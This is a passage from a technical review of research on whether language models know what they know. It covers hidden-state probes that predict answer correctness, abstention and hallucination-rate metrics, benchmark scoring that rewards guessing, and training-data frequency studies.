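| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| Maths word problems | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.50 |

The text classifier beat the probe on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the probe did better on birth years and cities for all six. The probe therefore seems to pick up something about the model that carries over to other factual questions. It doesn't detect correctness in general, because it was close to chance on maths word problems.

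Probes trained on the narrower sets transferred less reliably. The directions for different sets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that each probe had learned cues specific to its own questions.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, use a classifier on the hidden state at the first token of the answer to predict whether the answer is correct, and report an accuracy of about 75%. That figure depends heavily on how often the model is right. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the classifier judged 78.5% of the answers correctly, but predicting "correct" every time would have scored 73.5%, and the classifier's AUROC was only 0.62. It did much better for Qwen 2.5 7B, with an accuracy of 78.2% against a baseline of 56.7%, and an AUROC of 0.77.

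They got a higher AUROC (0.75–0.85) for all six models by converting each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and measuring how spread out these were. The most useful measurements came from the last layer, which produces the output probabilities, so some of this signal is available without a probe. But classifiers using only the earlier layers did better than those using only the last one.

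### Is the signal about the question or the model?

Like P(IK), a probe can succeed just by recognising the type of question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the probe can predict many of its errors by recognising history questions. Two-choice questions offer another shortcut. Faulty answer keys add to the problem. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other valid answers count as errors, and the probe learns to predict errors on similar questions.

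Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated how much such shortcuts contribute. They used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to have stored many facts, to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get right. They then compared it with a probe on Llama's own hidden states:

| Test set | AUROC of text encoder | AUROC of probe | Difference |
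|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, different topics in training and testing | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The probe's best score, 0.89, comes mainly from information in the question. When the researchers removed a shortcut, the probe's score fell but its lead over the text encoder grew. That lead is only a rough measure of what the probe learns about the model. An encoder this small may be poor at judging how famous a person is, so some of the lead could come from popularity.

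Seo and colleagues tested a much simpler signal than the probe by telling the model to answer in one word and using its probabilities for the first token. On the new ParaRel topics, this signal had an AUROC of 0.73, slightly better than the probe's 0.70.

Another control is to probe a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* found that a model's own hidden states predict whether it will answer correctly slightly better than another model's do. This advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the layers where recall takes place. Other models' hidden states do nearly as well partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that learns when one model will succeed is mostly right about the others. When the researchers reduced each question to its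 names and nouns, a substantial part of the predictive signal remained, so familiarity with these words probably explains much of it.

A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer has a further problem: it can learn from the answer's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. It also warns that crude automatic grading can create a signal that persists when the probe is tested on other datasets. For example, if a grader tends to reject long answers, a probe that detects long answers will appear to detect errors on every dataset it grades.

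### Comparing answers to the same question

*LUMOS* (2026) trains its probes on exactly one correct and one incorrect answer per question, so a probe can't use the question's difficulty to tell the two apart. The probe might partly learn to recognise text that the model wrote, because the incorrect answer usually comes from the model's own output and the correct one doesn't have to.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares several of a model's answers to each multiple-choice question. It reads the hidden state 48 tokens into each reply and keeps only the replies that have not given an answer by then. Across all questions, the hidden states scored 0.13 higher than a word-counting classifier at predicting correctness. Among replies to the same question, the lead was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

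The study also trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. The probe probably learned which option the model usually chooses for each question. When two replies to the same question ended in different options, it matched each reply's own choice only 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. On 155 replies that ended in a wrong answer, it picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's eventual choice 17% of the time. Because most of the model's answers were correct, the 70% probably reflects the model's usual choice rather than hidden knowledge of the right answer.

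A probe may also detect whether the model will answer at all. Cencerrado and colleagues labelled "I don't know" as incorrect, and questions that drew this reply got some of the lowest scores. The tester can already identify these questions from the replies, so removing them before training makes sense.

Among the answers the models gave, the scores seem to follow the model's confidence or the subject's fame. Of Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. The model was also right about the actor Jim Carter, but that question had one of the lowest scores. A question about A. A. Milne scored highly although the model's answer was ten years out.

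### Estimating what a model knows about a person

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, made a probe that predicts what share of questions about a subject a model would answer correctly, without needing the questions themselves. The model reads a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon", and the probe takes the hidden state at the end of the name, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. They trained and tested the probe on 3,472 people and things, with about five questions on each.

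Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.58–0.68 with the actual shares, compared with 0.25–0.32 for Wikipedia page views. This comparison understates how well popularity predicts the shares, because it used raw page views and a few subjects get an enormous number of them. In a second test, the researchers predicted the share of true claims in biographies written by the models. For one model, Vicuna 13B, a popularity measure based on the logarithm of page views correlated at 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66.

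A better control is to teach the model new facts and check whether the probe's prediction changes. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time, without retraining the probe. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 16 percentage points and the probe's prediction rose by 18. Page views can't explain this, since the subjects were no more famous than before. The probe could still be responding to the name becoming more familiar to the model instead of to the new facts. Training on text that repeats the name but contains none of the tested facts would help separate these two explanations.

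The fine-tuning also made the model worse at questions about other subjects. The researchers examined 85 of these subjects for which accuracy had dropped from 50% to 24% while the probe's prediction had barely changed (46% before and 49% after). They took the hidden states for each name from an earlier layer and inserted them near the end of the network, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points, almost to its original level. The model evidently still had the information but was failing to recall it, and the probe's prediction was a better guide to what was stored than the model's answers were. The researchers selected these subjects because the prediction had not fallen, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

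The probe gives one score for the model's overall knowledge of a subject, so a prediction of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model has stored the name of the military academy he attended.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes can detect such errors. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete sentences about 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended strongly on the name. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 16% were associated.

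They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
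| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, and contain little information about whether the answer is true. The probes easily detect unassociated errors, but page views alone do almost as well. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, so testing the probes on these errors is much like testing them on subjects matched for popularity. The probes still do somewhat better than chance, which suggests that they detect a little more than popularity.

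These hard cases are common for famous subjects. In the most popular group, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. In the least popular group, about one in 95 errors was associated.

The study doesn't divide the correct answers in the same way. Some must have depended on the name less than average, and these may include lucky guesses. Splitting the correct answers into two groups would bring the experiment closer to a test of recall against guessing.

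### Training on stored and missing facts

A few studies replace the usual label with an estimate of whether the model has stored the fact. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) calls a fact known if all of the model's sampled answers are right and unknown if all are wrong. Linear probes separated the two groups with a top accuracy above 85% in most set-ups. These labels exclude most blind lucky guesses. They also exclude questions that got a mix of right and wrong answers, which are probably the hardest to classify, so the accuracy would be lower on a full set of questions.

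Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried to separate fabrications from recall failures. As in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, they counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly six times out of six. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then put different texts before the question. The mildest was a request for precise, factual answers, and the strongest was three examples of questions with false answers. Depending on the text, the model and the question set, 4–24% of the answers about known facts were now wrong.

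A linear classifier then sorted hidden states from the end of the answer into three groups: correct answers about known facts, wrong answers about known facts, and wrong answers about unknown facts. It was right 60–70% of the time when the prompt contained false examples and about 50% of the time with the other texts, compared with 33% by chance. Hidden states therefore contain some information about why an answer is wrong, but any single classification would be unreliable.

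The labels seem reasonable, because adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors about known facts and at most about 3% of the others. But a correct guess that the model makes consistently by using a heuristic would still count as a known fact, since the three groups, unlike PRISM's four scenarios, have no separate class for correct guesses.

A probe of this kind also needs training data from the model it will test. Among facts that two models could both recall, the questions they got wrong after the added text overlapped by only 10–36%. Classifiers detected these errors better when trained on the model's own answers than when trained on ready-made right and wrong answers.

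### Thinking models and closed models

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on models that think before they answer. The probes used hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. The hidden states therefore still held some information that the linear probe could not extract.

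Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models because they can't see the activations. They could instead train a probe on an open model's hidden states to predict whether a closed model will answer a question correctly. From the closed model, they would need only its replies. The results in *Masked by Consensus* suggest that this could work fairly well, since models tend to succeed on the same questions. But for the same reason, the probe would mostly measure how hard a question is for models in general and would miss most of what is specific to the closed model, including which facts it has stored.

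## What does "I don't know" tell us, and why do models guess instead?

Testers who can't record a model's activations can still count how often it declines to answer, but "I don't know" doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Whether a model declines depends on how well it separates questions it would get right from questions it would get wrong (its discrimination), and on how confident it must be before it answers (its threshold). Two models with the same stored facts and equal discrimination can decline very different numbers of questions if their thresholds differ.

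Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 40 of them and would get 38 right. It is 50% confident on 20 and would get 10 right. It is 5% confident on the other 40 and would get 2 right. The table shows the results at three confidence thresholds, and the results if the model instead declines 60 questions at random.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
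|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Answer above 25% confidence | 48 | 12 | 40 | 80% | 36 | 23% |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% | 36 | 3% |
| Decline 60 at random | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 0 | 25% |

The net score is right answers minus wrong ones. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, so it measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. The model that answers everything has the highest accuracy, which here equals the number of right answers, while the most cautious model has the lowest hallucination rate. Declining at random also cuts the hallucination rate, from 100% to 25%, even though it requires no ability to tell which answers are likely to be right.

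Accuracy on attempted questions exposes the random refusals, but a model can raise it by answering only the questions it is most sure of. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most sure of. They therefore compare models at the same coverage, the share of questions answered.

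Real models differ just as much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per 100 than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got two more right. That puts it ahead on accuracy, but deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put it behind. Their similar accuracy doesn't prove that they have stored equally many facts, because gpt-5-thinking-mini may have stored some of the answers it didn't give.

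### Why true training text still produces false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof links writing statements to a yes/no task. Take all plausible statements of some type, such as claims about birthdays, and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The task is to sort a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

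error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it would classify as valid and the share of true text those statements account for.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead the model to write errors. If the model puts a false statement above the threshold, it has at least a small chance of writing it. If it puts a valid statement below the threshold, it gives that statement too little probability. When the model is calibrated and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, most of the missing probability goes to errors. The factor of 2 comes from each kind of statement making up half the mixture.

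A model can fail at sorting because it handles a pattern badly. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It can also fail because there is no pattern to learn. Nothing about a person determines their birthday, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers derive a limit from the training text itself. If S facts appear exactly once among N training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

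error rate ≥ S/N − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the birthday examples each contain the only mention of a person's birthday, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term matters for small collections. It is 0.90 for 10,000 examples, which is too large for the limit to be useful, but falls to 0.12 for a million and 0.005 for a billion.

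This result rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, then about 20% of future observations will be of something new. The share of facts seen once therefore indicates how often people will ask about facts the model has never seen. The limit would still hold if a model memorised every birthday it had seen once, so the result doesn't mean that models fail on those facts.

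The limit also applies only to reasonably calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it does poorly at matching the training text, which is what pretraining rewards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that later training could remove these errors. The limit has little bearing on recall failures, which made up most of the leading models' errors when Calderon and colleagues tested them on facts from Wikipedia.

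### How scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model scores best by never declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but a refusal may still score lower than a flawed answer under its scoring guide.

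A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and a refusal scores zero, a model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score for a blind guess at a birthday, with p = 1/365, and for a guess at someone's nationality from a telling name, with p = 0.9.

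| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Blind birthday guess | Nationality guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.90 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | +0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Even a tiny penalty means blind birthday guesses aren't worth making, while the nationality guess remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches 9. Penalty scoring therefore discourages only poor guesses, so a high net score doesn't show that a model recalled its answers.

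Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in their instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model can be best for every possible penalty. Their Nature article, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, includes experiments whose code asks four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining.

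Benchmark scoring does reward guessing, but the theory doesn't establish that this is the main reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Reward models trained on their ratings learn to favour the same answers, and this pressure would remain even if every benchmark penalised errors. Experiments with abstention rewards have also found that penalties in training don't reliably produce the intended caution.

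### What current scores imply about wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that does penalise errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets zero for a refusal, and the net score ranges from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best scored barely above zero.

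A year later, the leading models score far higher, on a version without the questions that had become easy for most models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest net score, 67, with 79% of questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% were refusals or partial answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore 12/21, or about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

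Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate alone doesn't show how many facts it can recall, but the rankings put an upper limit on its accuracy. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have scored above 64. With so few wrong answers, its accuracy can't be higher than about 66%, at least 13 points below Claude's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A low rate depends on a high threshold for answering, so even a model that has stored few facts can achieve one.

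FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test from Google, illustrates what accuracy leaves out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,104 questions, half of which are private. The questions reflect what many users want to know, but cover the least common of the eligible topics. As in WikiProfile, every answer appears in Wikipedia. The researchers also kept only questions that were hard for a set of open models, which should remove many that are easy to guess.

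In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on this test, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. Claude may have stored fewer of these facts or declined more questions, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone. Results from the smaller OpenAI models suggest that refusals matter. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0%, below the older o4-mini's 20.5%. It also scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, where it declined half the questions.

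### High abstention with few right answers

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models built mainly for Arabic, measures knowledge and abstention separately. One of its tests is SimpleQA-Verified, with 1,000 questions. The report gives each model's F-score, which combines accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions (as their harmonic mean), and its non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Together these determine how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined:

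| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3, 375 billion parameters | 30 | 63 | 907 | 32% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256 | 272 | 472 | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 276 | 2 | 72% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 752 | 248 | 0 | 75% | 100% |

Jais 3 has by far the lowest hallucination rate, yet two-thirds of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined, and most of its answers were right. A user has less reason to trust an answer from Jais 3 than one from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Jais 3 gives far fewer wrong answers in total.

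Jais 3 would not be the best choice on this test, whatever the penalty L. Its score is positive when L is below about 0.48, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash score much higher. With a larger L, its score is negative, so a program that declined every question would beat it. Jais 3 does better on AA-Omniscience, where it got 20.5% of the questions right and about 14% wrong.

Abstention also varies between tests. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, declined to answer 83% of the questions it didn't get right on AA-Omniscience, but 3% of those on SimpleQA-Verified. A tester who ran only one of these tests would get the wrong idea of how the model behaves.

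### What training to abstain changes

Developers can train a model to decline, or leave the model alone and add a filter that hides answers with low confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches on closed-book questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training can reduce errors by making the model answer better or by making it decline the right questions, and they separate these effects by counting:

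errors after = errors before − (answers corrected − answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines to answer 30 of them, including 24 it used to get wrong. On the other 70, it corrects five old errors and makes two new ones. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 + 2 = 13 errors in 70 answers, or about 19%.

One of the training methods, TruthRL, scores a right answer +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. At the same coverage, models trained this way made fewer errors than the original models with a filter. The whole advantage came from better answers, as the trained models were no better at choosing what to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions they declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy.

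This led Zhang and colleagues to train models only for accuracy and then add a filter, in this case a probe on the hidden states. The table gives average error rates among answered questions, with each row at the coverage of the abstention-trained models:

| Abstention training | Abstention-trained models | Original models with semantic-entropy filter | Accuracy-trained models with probe filter |
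|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A filter also lets users choose how cautious the system should be, while abstention training offered much less control. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL models with −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points for a refusal, which should have changed how often they declined. Yet the share of questions they answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, and a lower reward for refusing didn't always make a model answer more. This casts doubt on the idea that better scoring will fix guessing, though only for these small models and this method.

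Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, told Qwen3-14B how confident it had to be to answer and scored it accordingly. With a confidence threshold of τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer lost τ and a refusal scored zero. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale. Reinforcement learning with these rewards produced no consistent improvement.

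A separate model trained to judge the answers did better. At two thresholds not used in its training, 65% and 85%, it let through answers to 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, with an error rate of 14.5%. A filter using the original model's adjusted P(True) let through 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. But the judge was trained on TriviaQA, and its skill only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where it still scored worse than declining every question.

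Developers may also not know why their models abstain. The Jais 3 team did not isolate which part of the training made their models decline to answer so often. When the models think only briefly, they almost stop declining on SimpleQA-Verified, and their hallucination rate rises above 97% at every model size.

### What happens when a declined question gets an answer

If a model had stored nothing about the questions it declined, it should do no better than guessing when forced to answer them. The TruthRL results allow a rough check. On average, 15.7% of the questions the trained models declined were ones that the same models had answered correctly before the training.

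Some of those answers must have been guesses. Of the withheld answers, 15.7% were right. Correcting for guessing puts the stored share at about 11% if the guess floor is 5%, and at less than 1% if it is 15%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the floor, so the stored share could be inside or outside that range.

Jais 3 offers a second, weaker check. When its largest model thinks briefly, it answers nearly every SimpleQA-Verified question and its F-score rises, so its accuracy must have gone up from 3.0% to at least 5.4%. That could mean as few as 24 more right answers from around 900 more attempts, which good guessing might well produce. The shorter thinking may also have changed the answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcing the model to answer.

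Other experiments differed widely in how often a model that refused could have answered correctly. The answers Kazei forced were hardly ever right, but those refusals were all on questions about events after the training cutoff. In Tao and colleagues' test, forcing answers roughly doubled Llama 3 70B's accuracy on popular subjects. A refusal is good evidence that the model doesn't know a fact if it couldn't have seen that fact in training, but much weaker evidence if the subject is famous.

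None of these experiments measured how often forced answers are right through guessing alone. A tester could measure this by also forcing the model to answer questions about events after its training cutoff, chosen to be about as easy to guess. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the model knew about the questions it had refused to answer.

### Not knowing an answer and having no answer to know

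A model may also decline because the question has no answer. It should say "I don't know" when asked for an obscure chemist's birthday that it hasn't stored, but if asked when Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, it should say that he won only one. That correction takes stored knowledge, so it isn't a sign of ignorance, and forcing the model to give a date wouldn't measure recall.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signals detect both problems. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, about half of which have no answer. Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real questions from the website Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models:

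| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false assumption (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

A model's confidence in an answer is some guide to whether the answer is right, but a very poor guide to whether the question has an answer. On CREPE it was close to useless, because the models answered questions with false assumptions as fluently as sound ones. Most of the probe's near-perfect result on SelfAware comes from the wording of the questions, because the unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical, are about different subjects from the answerable ones. CREPE's questions all come from one source, so the probe's lead there over predictions from wording alone is a better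 guide to what the hidden states add.

When asked directly whether a question's assumption was sound, the models reached an AUROC of at most 0.67 on CREPE. Telling a model to check assumptions before answering made it challenge sound and false assumptions alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Wagner tripled the share of justified challenges by using the probe to decide which questions should get that instruction.

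In one of Wagner's tests, Gemma 2 2B was noticeably less confident about invented countries than about real ones (an AUROC of 0.90). But *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat non-existent concepts much like rare real ones. Invented countries may be easier to detect because there are only about 200 real ones and a model has read about all of them, so an unfamiliar country is probably fake, while an unfamiliar technical term could easily be real.

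Wagner sets two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right, because one confidence score can't handle both. The aim was to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and keep the wrong-answer rate to 50% or less. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single confidence threshold strict enough to meet both limits kept 31% of the model's correct answers, compared with 75% for the two thresholds.

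## Can the training data settle whether a fact was stored?

Refusals, confidence scores and probe results all come from the model itself. Its training text is separate evidence, since a model can't have stored a fact that wasn't in that text. But most developers keep the text private, so researchers first used rough substitutes.

### Page views and document counts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a simple substitute for counting its mentions in the training data. It tested ten models on PopQA, a new set of about 14,000 questions of 16 types made from Wikidata facts. For almost every type of question, models were right more often about popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even for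 GPT-3, page views therefore account for only about a sixth of the variation in which answers were right (0.4 squared is 0.16).

On questions about a subject's country, the models scored well, and their accuracy did not depend on the subject's popularity. Guessing would produce this pattern, because a name can hint at a person's country equally well whether the person is obscure or famous. Answers to questions about authors and directors are harder to guess. On those questions, the larger models scored lower and their accuracy depended more on popularity.

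Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the trivia accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model with public training text, rose from 25% to above 55%. Questions with few such documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, since on a second set of questions, people who could see the relevant text did best on those with the fewest documents.

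To test cause and effect, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the model had already answered poorly.

A "relevant" document doesn't always state the fact. When the researchers read 300 of them, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only about three that give the answer.

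Guessing could also produce part of the correlation, because a common answer such as France appears alongside many subjects and is also what a model that was guessing would choose. But this probably doesn't explain the results for rare facts. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mentioned the answer.

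These counts can help with closed models too. Across five collections of training text, the counts for trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87–0.97, so a fact that is rare in a public collection is probably rare in a private one.

Even better counts of how often a fact appears in the training data leave much of a model's accuracy unexplained. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled mentions of each person, place and thing in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", then trained models with up to a billion parameters on the text. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views did. Yet during training, the largest model began to answer correctly about 8% of the facts that appeared only 1–10 times, and stopped answering correctly about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of these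 changes may only reflect guessing, because a single correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned.

### Searching the training text for the answer

When the training text is public, researchers can search it for the fact. Gu, Jedidi and Lin did this in *NanoKnow* (2026) for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages and kept those that contained the answer. Another language model then judged whether the surrounding passage answered the question. This check ruled out about a tenth of the questions for which a page had been kept. For example, the answer to a question about the subject of a Justin Bieber song was Rihanna, but the passage containing her name was about Icelandic musicians.

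The 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 19.6% of the Google search questions that had a supporting page and 0.8% of those that had none. On SQuAD questions without their passages, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting pages as on questions with 1–5.

A supporting page in the training data shows that the model could have learned the fact, but not that it did. Nanochat models with 561 million parameters answered fewer than 1% of the supported questions with an exact match. The best 2.2-billion-parameter models still got three-quarters of the supported search questions wrong.

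Finding no page doesn't prove that the fact was absent. If only the first 100 matches are checked, the right page might be the 101st, or it might put the fact in other words. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that just call the team "the Bills". Adding nicknames to the search isn't a good solution, because the share of correct matches fell as low as 27% when Gottesman and colleagues tried it. A model can also infer an answer that appears nowhere in its training text.

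Even so, Gu and colleagues' figures of 0.8% and 1.5% cover everything the search missed, as well as inference and lucky guesses. The total is very low for this small model and these questions, but a larger model would guess better.

### Facts seen once and facts from after the cutoff

*LUMOS* gives an idea of how much better. It tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training text, on questions with four options. Some questions were about things whose names appear exactly once in that text, like the once-mentioned birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof. Others were about events after the models' cutoff. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, the share of its eleven answers that chose its most common option, and the average score that a probe gave the correct answer.

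| Questions about | Accuracy | Agreement | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things named often in the training text | 87% | 93% | 82% |
| Things named once | 54% | 74% | 84% |
| Later events, from Wikipedia | 48% | 77% | 81% |
| Later events, from RealTime QA | 25% | 68% | 42% |

Blind guessing would score 25%, and correcting for that suggests the model had stored 38% of the facts about things named once. But if it guesses about these as well as it does about later events from Wikipedia, the estimate falls to 12%. The comparison is loose, because the sets cover different subjects and some questions about later events can be answered from older knowledge. Larger models also guess better. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 68% on things named once, but also 61% and 42% on the two sets of later events.

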